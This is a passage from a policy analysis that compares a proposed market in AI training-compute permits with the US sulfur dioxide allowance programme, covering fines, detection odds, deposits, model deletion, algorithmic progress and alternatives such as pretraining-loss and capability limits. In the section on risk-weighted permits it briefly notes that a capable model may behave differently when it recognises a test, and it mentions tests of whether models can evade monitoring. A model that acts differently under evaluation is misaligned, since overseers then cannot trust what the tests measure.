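In a working permit market, a developer that trains without permits saves what they would have cost. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, permits for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $100 million. The sulfur fine was $2,000 per ton when an allowance for one ton cost $150, and a fine in the same proportion would be about $1.3 billion for this run. If the developer also had to surrender replacement permits, a 7 percent chance of detection would be enough to cancel the expected gain, as it was for sulfur.

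But a developer may find no permits for sale if its competitors hold on to theirs. If it trains anyway, it gains the whole commercial value of the run, which could be billions of dollars. Anthropic, for example, presumably expects to earn back more than the nearly $10 billion that Josh You estimates it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

Suppose a forbidden run would bring a developer $2 billion in profit, which is less than three weeks of spending at Anthropic's rate. Suppose also that the developer has $50 billion in annual revenue. Existing AI laws set these maximum fines:

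- The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. For this developer the maximum is $1.5 billion.
- California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.
- New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 had $10 million and $30 million.

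None of these laws sets a quota, but a quota law with the same maximum fines could deter violations that earn up to the following profits.

| Law | Maximum fine | If detection is certain | At a 50% chance | At a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $150 million |

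The two state fines are both smaller than the $100 million price of the permits. The European fine is in the right range but too small to deter the $2 billion run, even if the regulator always detected violations. The EU's highest fine, 7 percent of turnover, applies to banned uses of AI such as social scoring. For this developer that would be $3.5 billion, which would be enough if the chance of detection were above 57 percent.

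The fine that would deter the run is $2 billion divided by the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.2 billion | 4% |
| 50% | $4 billion | 8% |
| 25% | $8 billion | 16% |
| 10% | $20 billion | 40% |
| 7% | $28.6 billion | 57% |

A legislature could reach these amounts without writing a huge fine into the law. The sulfur statute counts each excess ton as a separate violation. If an AI law did the same for each 10²² FLOP over the limit, a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any permits would count as 5,000 violations. At SB 53's $1 million per violation, the total penalty would be $5 billion.

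Such a fine might be impossible to collect in full. A developer can't pay more than it has, so raising the fine beyond that amount wouldn't deter it any further. A start-up that expects to fail unless it catches up with the leaders has little to lose from a fine. Some executives also believe that the first company to build superintelligence will gain far more than $2 billion, and no fine they could pay would outweigh the gain they expect.

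Better detection is therefore more useful than a bigger fine. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent cuts the necessary fine from $20 billion to $4 billion. A secret frontier-scale training run would occupy tens of thousands of chips for months and involve many employees, any of whom could report it. A 50 percent chance of catching a large American developer therefore seems achievable. Research disguised as customer service or safety work would be much harder to detect.

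### Which violations could be automatic?

EPA could charge its fine without a hearing because owners had little left to dispute once they had reported their emissions. A regulator could do the same for a quota measured in chip-hours, using the total the developer reported and its cloud providers' records. But under a cap on capabilities research, if a company classified a project as safety research and an auditor disagreed, the company would want to argue its case before paying $4 billion, and a court would probably let it.

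Measurement error causes a related problem. A company that uses exactly its limit of 150,000 chips might appear to be using 155,000. An automatic fine would then punish it for the auditor's error, as EPA's early rules punished owners for clerical errors. The regulator could require a company to surrender only extra quota if it exceeds its limit by up to, say, 5 percent, and reserve the fine for larger excesses. Companies would soon treat this margin as part of their limit, so the regulator would have to lower the cap to compensate.

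The 60-day grace period would also work differently for AI developers. Power plant owners could count on finding a seller, since thousands of allowance transfers took place every year. An AI developer that accidentally exceeded its quota would have to buy from one of a few competitors, all of whom would know about the fine. They could demand almost as much as the fine, or refuse to sell and let the developer pay it. The regulator could prevent this by holding back some permits and selling them at a high fixed price during the grace period, though it would have to count them within the cap.

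### Why surrendering later permits does not undo the harm

In 2004, some plants emitted 465 tons more than their allowances covered. EPA took 465 replacement allowances from them to ensure "no net increase in emissions" (EPA 2005), so they could emit 465 fewer tons later. Lakes acidify over decades, so moving a few hundred tons from one year to another makes almost no difference to them.

Suppose a developer has a quota of 100 units of compute a year. In the first year it uses 150 units to train a model, and the regulator cuts its quota for the second year to 50. Its total over the two years is still 200 units, as the cap requires, but it has finished a larger model than its quota allowed, perhaps a year earlier than it legally could have, and it keeps the model. In effect, the regulator has fined the developer but let it borrow compute from the following year, which the sulfur programme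 prohibited.

The developer can also use the model to make up for the smaller quota by having it write training data, run experiments and suggest better methods. If this halves the compute needed for the same research, the developer can do as much with 50 units in the second year as it could have done with 100 without the model, so losing the quota does not slow its research.

Taking away two or three permits for each one missing would make the violation more expensive, but it would not get rid of the model trained without enough permits. For people who want a cap to gain time, the harm is that the model exists too early. Someone may also steal or publish the model before the regulator acts, and then no penalty on the developer can stop others from using it.

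### Stopping the run, holding a deposit or taking the model

The EPA could settle accounts once a year because the damage a plant could do in that time was limited. A large training run can start and finish within a year, so an annual check could come too late to stop it. A regulator could instead require developers to hold permits before using compute, and check their use every week.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If the developer had permits for only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would run out after 80 days. A weekly check would catch the excess by day 87, when it would be at most 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7 percent of the planned run. The regulator could then order the developer to stop and, if it refused, order its cloud provider to cut off its access to the chips. A developer that owned its data centres would be harder to stop without inspectors on site.

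The developer would keep a partly trained model, but it would have had permits for most of that training. The rule would have to cover saved copies of the unfinished model, so that the developer couldn't wait a few weeks and resume training without permits. Weekly checks would not detect a run that the developer hides entirely.

The regulator could require a developer to pay a deposit before a large training run, then refund it after an audit unless the developer had broken its limit. American coal companies already post similar bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Because the regulator would already hold the money, it could collect the penalty even if the developer couldn't pay later, and a developer that disputed the penalty would be the one that had to go to court.

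A deposit is also expensive. To deter the $2 billion run at a 50 percent chance of detection, it would have to be $4 billion. If the regulator invested the deposit in government bonds, and the developer's cost of capital were five percentage points above the bonds' yield, the deposit would cost the developer $200 million a year. Large developers could afford this but many smaller competitors couldn't, so a deposit that rose with the size of the run would be fairer.

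**Loss of a licence.** Instead of adding a fine, the regulator could take away the profit by forbidding the developer to sell the model. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the regulator always acted before the model had earned anything, the developer would profit only when it escaped detection, and the fine needed would fall to

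profit × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

A sales ban would reduce the fine needed to deter the $2 billion run from $4 billion to $2 billion if the chance of detection is 50 percent, but only from $20 billion to $18 billion if it is 10 percent. The ban therefore helps much less when detection is unlikely. It would also have to cover internal use, because otherwise the developer could still use the model in its own research.

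A regulator could go further and suspend all of the developer's products. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, each month of suspension would cost about $4 billion in sales. But the threat may not be credible if hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on those products. The Los Angeles regulator faced the same difficulty with power plants in 2001, when California was short of electricity.

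American regulators have made companies delete models before. In 2021 a Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Deleting a model trained over quota would come closest of any penalty to undoing the violation, and the developer would lose everything it had spent on the training run.

It is hard to make sure that every copy is deleted. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. The developer may also have used the model to write training data for other models. A regulator could identify those models using Aguirre's rule for tracing the computation behind a model, but only if the developer had kept honest records. The staff would also still have the knowledge they gained from the run.

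A milder remedy would be to lock the model away until the developer had saved enough unused quota to cover it. This would resemble the sulfur offset more closely than a cut in next year's quota would, because the developer would lose the time it had gained by exceeding its quota. An outside custodian would have to hold the only copy, and guaranteeing that no other copy exists is as hard as guaranteeing deletion.

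Executives who knowingly approve a forbidden run could face prison, as managers who certify false emissions reports do. That threat doesn't depend on how much money the company has, and executives can't pass the penalty on to shareholders. It might also make employees less willing to take part in a hidden run, which would raise the chance of detection. Prosecutors would have to prove in court that the executives acted knowingly, so this penalty could never be automatic.

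## Does a unit of compute stand for harm as a ton of sulfur dioxide does?

A sulfur dioxide allowance covered one ton of emissions, regardless of where the plant was or what coal it burned. This made allowances easy to trade, because buyers didn't need to check where they came from. But the programme controlled harm only to the extent that each ton did about the same damage, which was only roughly true. The link between compute and the harm people fear from AI is even looser.

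### Where the tons fell

Chan and colleagues found that sulfur trades tended to move pollution towards more crowded places. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) estimated what the programme would gain from a rule that took location into account. Their computer model covers about 10,000 sources of American air pollution. It calculates the national damage from all emissions in 2002, most of it from early deaths, then recalculates it after adding one ton from a single source. The difference is the marginal damage of a ton from that source.

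A summary written for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, compares sulfur dioxide emissions from Klamath County in rural Oregon with those from Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City. A ton from Hudson County does about 50 times as much damage as a ton from Klamath County. These two counties are close to the extremes. A ton from Tyler County, Texas, does 2.5 times as much damage as one from Klamath County, which is more than a ton does at a quarter of all sources.

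Muller and Mendelsohn would replace ton-for-ton trading with fixed trading ratios, so that every trade satisfies

tons the seller cuts × seller's damage per ton = tons the buyer adds × buyer's damage per ton

Suppose a ton of sulfur dioxide does $400 of damage in Klamath and $20,000 in Hudson. Under Title IV, a source in Hudson could buy 1,000 allowances from one in Klamath, which would add $20 million of damage in Hudson and remove $400,000 in Klamath. With a trading ratio of 50 to 1, the Hudson source would have to pay for 50,000 tons of cuts in Klamath to emit the same 1,000 tons, and total damage would not change.

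Economists had suggested other ways to deal with location. A regulator could divide the country into zones and forbid trade between them, but each zone might have too few traders for a working market. It could also issue separate permits for every place where pollution lands, but each plant would then have to trade in many markets at once. Fixed ratios avoid both problems if the regulator has a good estimate of the damage from every source.

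Muller and Mendelsohn estimated the gain from trading ratios at $310 million to $940 million a year, though they later corrected the mortality rates behind these figures. That is more than the roughly $200 million that Chan and colleagues estimated trading itself saved in 2002. In a published comment on Muller and Mendelsohn's paper, Fraas and Lutter (2012) replied that damage estimates for individual sources were not ready for use in regulation. The dollar amounts do depend on contestable choices. For example, Muller and Mendelsohn used a value of about $2 million per life, a third of the one Chan and colleagues used. The ratios are more robust than the dollar amounts, because a higher value per life raises the damage from nearly every source in about the same proportion.

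They also found that setting the national total at the right level would be worth many times more than the ratios. Congress had picked its target partly for political reasons and partly by looking for the point where further cuts became much more expensive. Schmalensee and Stavins note that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of other targets.

People had also worried that trading would create hot spots, places where sulfur dioxide built up to unacceptable concentrations. Schmalensee and Stavins report that no significant ones appeared. This is consistent with Muller and Mendelsohn, because a trade can expose millions of people to slightly dirtier air without making the air dangerous in any one place. Title IV also left in force the older standards that limited local pollution, and buying allowances did not exempt a plant from them.

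### Cleaner coal and better algorithms

A power plant that switches to coal with half the sulfur needs half as many allowances and does half the damage. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute also needs half as many permits, but if the danger comes from what the model can do, the model is just as dangerous. The developer can then use the spare permits to train a more capable model.

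The difference is that a sulfur dioxide permit counts tons of the pollutant itself, while a compute permit would count FLOPs, which are an input, like coal. Capping compute is therefore like capping the tons of coal that plants burn while the coal's sulfur content rises every year.

How much more depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the problem that no single test works for long. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. To join many tests into one scale, the researchers gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

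score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year.

According to Epoch AI, where most of the team work, the researchers then combined the capability scores with estimates of each model's training compute, and separated the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. Each year, developers needed about one-sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. The method treats capability as a single number, which the researchers admit is a simplification. It also shares the faults of the tests, including the tendency of developers to train models for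 them.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure for a narrower question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, published it in December. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement is about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a value between 2 and 200.

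These figures are for developers trying to match a capability that someone else has already demonstrated. They can copy published methods and train on the leader's output, so it makes sense that they improve faster. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year, but it covered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

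### A limit that loosens by itself

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, then after *n* years a training run at a fixed limit *L* can achieve what would have taken *L* × *r*ⁿ at the start. At a sixfold improvement each year, a run at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could after two years match one that would originally have taken 36 times as much compute. To keep the permitted capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the limit to *L* ÷ *r*ⁿ, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in this example.

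| Algorithmic progress per year | What a fixed limit is worth after two years | Limit that would hold capability level | H100 chips needed to reach that limit in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times as much | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
| 6-fold | 36 times as much | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 810 |
| 16-fold | 256 times as much | 3.9 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times as much | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |

The last column assumes 40 percent utilisation. Training at the original limit of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. If the limit falls sixfold a year, about a hundred servers could reach it in 100 days after two years, and if it falls 60-fold a year, one server could. Long before then, training at the limit would no longer be hard to hide, which is what made compute attractive to regulate.

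If training algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the compute limit would have to halve every 4.6 months to compensate. The sulfur cap tightened sharply once, in 2000, on a date Congress had set ten years earlier. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty has countries review its compute limit at least once a year, so the effective limit could rise as much as sixfold between reviews.

A regulator would probably need a smaller cut than the table shows, because some improvements save much compute only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of a model for each token might save 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a regulator lowered the limit, developers would therefore also lose some of their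 gains from better methods. Nobody has published the measurements needed to estimate how large that loss would be.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is the clearest evidence so far that better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a frontier model. If permits had been required only for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, most of those models would not have needed one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had recommended using such thresholds only as a first filter and updating them as the technology changed.

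In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. *Plan A*, for example, would publish all AI research on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of it. If small clusters are enough for dangerous use, publication helps people whose clusters inspectors can't see. Another user added that a pause could not last as long because hidden projects would be easier than the plan's designers had thought.

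Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the same forum about the size of AI models, was less alarmed. Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Nesov supposes that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods have since made training three times as efficient. If so, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, or the 29,000 chips above. On those numbers, the agreements could still work for now, though for less time than their designers planned.

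Kaplan thinks that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. A quota that covered research as well as training could therefore slow the algorithmic progress that makes the quota less effective.

### Can a research quota slow algorithmic progress?

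Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this argument into a model. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, where length means how long a person would need. Time horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is how far better algorithms multiply its value. Algorithms improve according to

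d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* is how strongly progress responds to it, and *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. After a while, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Training compute has grown along with experimental compute, so the model predicts that halving the growth rate of both would halve the growth rate of time horizon.

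A quota would restrict research compute more than slower growth would, because it would stop that compute from growing or even cut it. The effect is easiest to see with *β* and *λ* both set to 1, an arbitrary choice that makes progress proportional to the compute used for experiments. Suppose algorithms are improving sixfold a year when the quota begins.

| Compute for experiments | Algorithmic gain after two years | Training limit that would hold capability level |
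|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing sixfold a year | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Stays at its starting level | 4.6-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Falls to 30 percent and stays there | 2.1-fold | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

If a company buys no more chips, the last row is close to the cut in Larsen and Dean's example, from 66 to 20 percent of the company's compute. In that case, a limit on training would have to fall by about half in two years, instead of by 97 percent. Other values give less dramatic results. For example, with *β* and *λ* at 0.5, the gain in the middle row is 7.8-fold.

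Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same methods at several sizes, so differences in time horizon should come from compute alone. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to their prediction, with some levelling off at the largest sizes. They don't consider this decisive, and it tests compute's effect on capability more than its effect on algorithms. They then put OpenAI's spending forecasts into the model. Compute grows more slowly towards 2030 in those forecasts, so the projected date for AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033.

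The model also assumes that time horizon has grown at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that this growth accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A change of method can evidently raise the growth rate without a matching increase in compute.

The most important assumption is that compute, not labour, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Many supporters of a quota want to prevent that outcome most. In an appendix, they add research labour to the model. If labour and compute count equally and *β* equals *λ*, a sixfold yearly increase in labour would make algorithms about 2.4 times better each year, even with no growth in compute for experiments.

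AI agents could supply that labour. They run on chips too, and Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities research includes the compute that agents use for it, so a quota would limit their number at first. But better algorithms reduce the compute each agent needs, so the same quota would then support more agents, which could find even better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much finding new ideas requires large experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that compute was still a serious constraint when it was written. It estimates that AI had sped up engineering at the leading companies by a factor of 1.6 but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2, partly because experiments also need compute.

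A research quota is therefore more likely to limit harm than a quota on training runs, but its advantage could shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

### Ten small runs or one large one

Suppose a regulator gives ten developers 10²⁶ FLOP each. If one of them buys the other nine shares, it can do a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The trade doesn't change the total compute allowed, and for sulfur the total was most of what mattered.

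If a developer buys the quotas for ten equal training runs and uses them for one large run, the resulting model will be more capable than any of the ten smaller ones would have been. Algorithmic progress that makes training six times as efficient each year would take about 15 months to match a tenfold increase in compute. The trade would therefore produce a model that the cap was supposed to delay by more than a year. If Davidson is right that larger runs also get more out of existing methods, the lead would be longer.

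Muller and Mendelsohn's trading ratios don't carry over directly to compute. The ratios depend on where a plant is, and Muller and Mendelsohn treat the damage from one more ton as about the same however much the plant emits. For a training run, the damage from one more FLOP may depend mostly on how many FLOP the run has already used, so no fixed ratio between two developers would be right for long.

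The ratio could rise with the size of the run instead. For example, a regulator could require

permits needed = (training compute)² ÷ 10²⁶

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need one share, and a run of 2 × 10²⁶ would need four. A developer that bought all ten shares could train a model with 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is equivalent to about 8 months of progress instead of 15. Developers would have a strong reason to report one run as several, so the regulator would need a rule like Aguirre's for tracing all the compute that went into a model.

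People who mainly fear that a careless developer will release something dangerous might prefer to concentrate compute in one large, closely inspected training run rather than ten separate ones. Those who fear losing control of the most capable system would have reason to prefer the smaller runs. A regulator has to decide which danger the permits stand for before it can say whether a trade is harmless. EPA never faced this choice, because reducing sulfur dioxide was better for both lakes and lungs.

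Size is also an imperfect guide to danger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better at pretraining than its reasoning model o3. But GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while o3, which had more reinforcement learning, scored 149.

### A ceiling on each run

The simplest protection against a single huge training run is to limit the size of every run. Developers could trade shares of the total compute, but no run could exceed, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. This limit would serve the same purpose as local air standards did under the sulfur programme.

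A ceiling on the compute used in each training run would have to fall as algorithms improved, for the reasons above, and it would not make trading harmless. A developer that bought nine shares in addition to its own could do ten runs at the ceiling, or one run and many experiments. On Whitfill and colleagues' model, those experiments would speed up its algorithmic progress, so its next AI system would be better under the same ceiling. The ceiling also wouldn't limit the compute used after training. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that agents solve harder tasks when they may use more compute while working on them. Adding a limit on how much research compute one company can hold would partly address these problems.

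### Weighting permits by risk

Under Christoph's risk multiplier, a riskier developer needs more permits for the same compute. This is the closest thing in AI policy to a damage-based trading ratio, but it has three difficulties that the sulfur ratios did not have.

A regulator can estimate the damage from sulfur dioxide by combining weather models with death rates among people who breathe dirty air, but Fraas and Lutter thought the estimates were too uncertain to use. AI has not yet caused the catastrophes that the multiplier is meant to account for, so evaluators would have no similar record of harm to work from.

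Timing is another problem. Regulators know a plant's location before it burns any coal, but a developer needs its permits before training starts, when there is no model to test. The multiplier therefore has to be based on the developer's earlier models and promised safeguards. The regulator could set a high multiplier at first and return some permits after testing the finished model, which would at least make the developer pay for the uncertainty.

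Finally, a multiplier based on evaluations would be easier to manipulate than one based on a power plant's location, which the owner can't disguise. A developer can prepare for an evaluation, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers will try harder to get a lower multiplier the more it is worth.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different quantity to limit in November 2026. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of

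−ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

A model would have a loss of 0 if it always predicted the right token with certainty, and 0.69 if it always gave the right token a probability of one half. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures the same thing.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that new abilities mostly come from better prediction, so developers could use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

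Such a limit would solve the problem of better algorithms in pretraining. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, the developer reaches the limit with half the compute, and the regulator doesn't have to lower the limit.

It would also react to changes that a count of FLOP could miss. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI about 11 months at the old rate and takes less than seven weeks at the new one.

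The main objection is that pretraining is only part of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Kaplan has similar figures from Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own safety problems.

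Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 98. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.98 and 0.70. Only the second would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of text would remove this distortion.

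Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could put together such a text fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. A developer could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give the first Z in the test a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler version. A developer might also have honest reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token.

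A loss limit, like a limit on training runs, would leave a software overhang of unused algorithms. Larsen and colleagues say nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem. Under a cap on research compute, chips would pile up, and a company could switch them back to research. They still favour a loss limit over nothing, and would prefer to combine it with limits on algorithmic research. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

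Loss limits also can't be traded, because permits have to add up to a total and losses don't. Two developers who each have the right to train a model to a loss of 0.75 can't combine those rights to train one model to 0.70, and a regulator can't divide a national loss among ten companies. Pachocki's proposal could replace the ceiling on each run, but a market would still need compute as its unit.

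### Limits on measured capability

Kaplan would rather judge the finished model. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes combining tests of what a model can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to developing new systems.

These measurements are closer to the harm than FLOP or loss, and they include the effects of reinforcement learning, but they are much less exact than a smokestack monitor's readings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent experience of METR, an evaluation group. AISI found that letting an agent use more compute changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Two evaluators who allow different amounts of compute could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed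 a limit. Like the risk multiplier, a capability limit applies only after training.

Measured capability might work better as a guide for setting the compute quota than as a limit itself. Developers would still trade FLOP or chip-hours, which an auditor can count. Each quarter, the regulator would estimate how much compute a given capability required and reduce the total quota to match. If that requirement fell sixfold a year, the quota would shrink by about 36 percent every quarter. Ho and colleagues' method could help, since in simulations it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

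To estimate efficiency that often, the regulator would need to see developers' newest methods, which are among their most valuable secrets. Every improvement a developer reported would shrink next quarter's quota, so developers would have a reason to leave some unreported. Under the Acid Rain Program, a utility that found cleaner coal could keep the allowances it saved, so it had no reason to hide the find.

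## Who sets the cap, and can it be changed?

A compute quota would have to shrink several times a year to keep up with better algorithms, so some authority needs the legal power to shrink it. Only Congress could lower the Acid Rain Program's cap. It never did, and the allowance market collapsed after EPA tried to tighten the limit by other means.

### The bargain of 1990

The Clean Air Act Amendments passed the Senate 89 to 11 and the House 401 to 21. Schmalensee and Stavins report that 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber voted in favour, along with 91 percent of Democratic senators and 96 percent of Democratic representatives. Environmental disputes at the time divided regions more than parties. States that mined or burned high-sulfur coal had the most to lose, and Congress could compensate them with free allowances.

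An auction would have raised money the government could have used to cut other taxes. Nobody argued for one on those grounds in 1990, and utilities and consumer groups would have fought it. Regulators set electricity prices according to what utilities spent, so people assumed free allowances would keep bills down rather than add to profits.

In Phase II, this bargaining hardly affected the total, because a more generous formula for one state's plants left fewer allowances for everyone else's. The total was looser in Phase I, when the U.S. Code gave most of the listed plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio an extra 200,000 allowances a year between them from 1995 to 1999. Those allowances covered a million tons and were worth about $150 million at $150 each. Owners also kept a plant's allowances if they closed it, so they had no reason to run an old plant just to keep them.

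Congress never voted separately on how to divide the allowances. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, simulated such votes and found that the actual division would probably have beaten the plausible alternatives. They saw clear signs of lobbying for special treatment, but simple models of interest-group politics could not explain how the allowances were divided.

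A similar bargain was much harder to strike in 2009. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill for carbon dioxide by only 219 votes to 212, with support from 83 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans. Opponents called it "cap-and-tax", and the Senate gave up on its own version in 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins suggest that President Obama may have helped the opponents by proposing a budget that counted on revenue from auctioning every permit.

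### What could Congress offer AI developers?

The obvious equivalent is free permits. Suppose the government divides 1,000 free permits, each for 10²⁴ FLOP, among four hypothetical developers. The table shows how each allocation rule would affect them.

| Developer | Training compute two years ago (10²⁴ FLOP) | Training compute last year (10²⁴ FLOP) | Permits based on two years ago | Permits based on last year | Equal shares |
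|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, now the leader | 100 | 600 | 400 | 600 | 250 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| C | 50 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 250 |
| D, a newcomer | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 |

At the hypothetical price of $2 million per permit, moving the baseline by one year is worth $400 million to A. Congress had an easier choice in 1990, because the power industry changed slowly and fuel use from 1985 to 1987 was still a fair guide to a plant's size. An old baseline for compute would reward companies that have since fallen behind and give newcomers nothing, while a recent one would favour the leader. If Congress announced a future baseline year, every developer would have a reason to train as much as possible in that year.

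No regulator sets AI developers' prices, so developers could keep the value of free permits as profit. This makes free permits harder to justify than they were for utilities. Christoph's proposal and *Plan A* would auction permits instead. The auctions would win support from whoever received the revenue, such as poorer countries or the public, but would offer developers nothing.

Developers might still accept a cap in return for two other things: a limit on their competitors and a single national law. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear that no company can slow down alone, and a cap would slow them all. The leading company would probably benefit most, because a cap would help preserve its lead. AI companies have also lobbied Congress to override state AI laws, and Congress could combine that with a quota without issuing extra permits. This would hurt states that want stricter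 rules of their own.

### EPA's attempt to tighten the sulfur cap

By the late 1990s, power plants clearly needed to cut sulfur dioxide further, because research had linked fine particles to early deaths. The low allowance price also suggested that more cuts would be cheap. But Title IV did not let EPA change the cap in response to new evidence about costs or benefits. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have lowered the cap. The bill failed in a Senate committee in March 2005.

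EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule two months later. The rule relied on another part of the Clean Air Act, which forbids pollution in one state from contributing significantly to another state's failure to meet air-quality standards. It covered 28 states, mostly in the East, and Washington, D.C. To reduce sulfur dioxide, it made each Title IV allowance cover less pollution. From 2010, plants that traded under the rule would have to surrender two allowances for each ton they emitted. From 2015, EPA wanted emissions 65 percent below what the allowances permitted, so plants would need about 2.86 allowances for each ton (1 ÷ 0.35).

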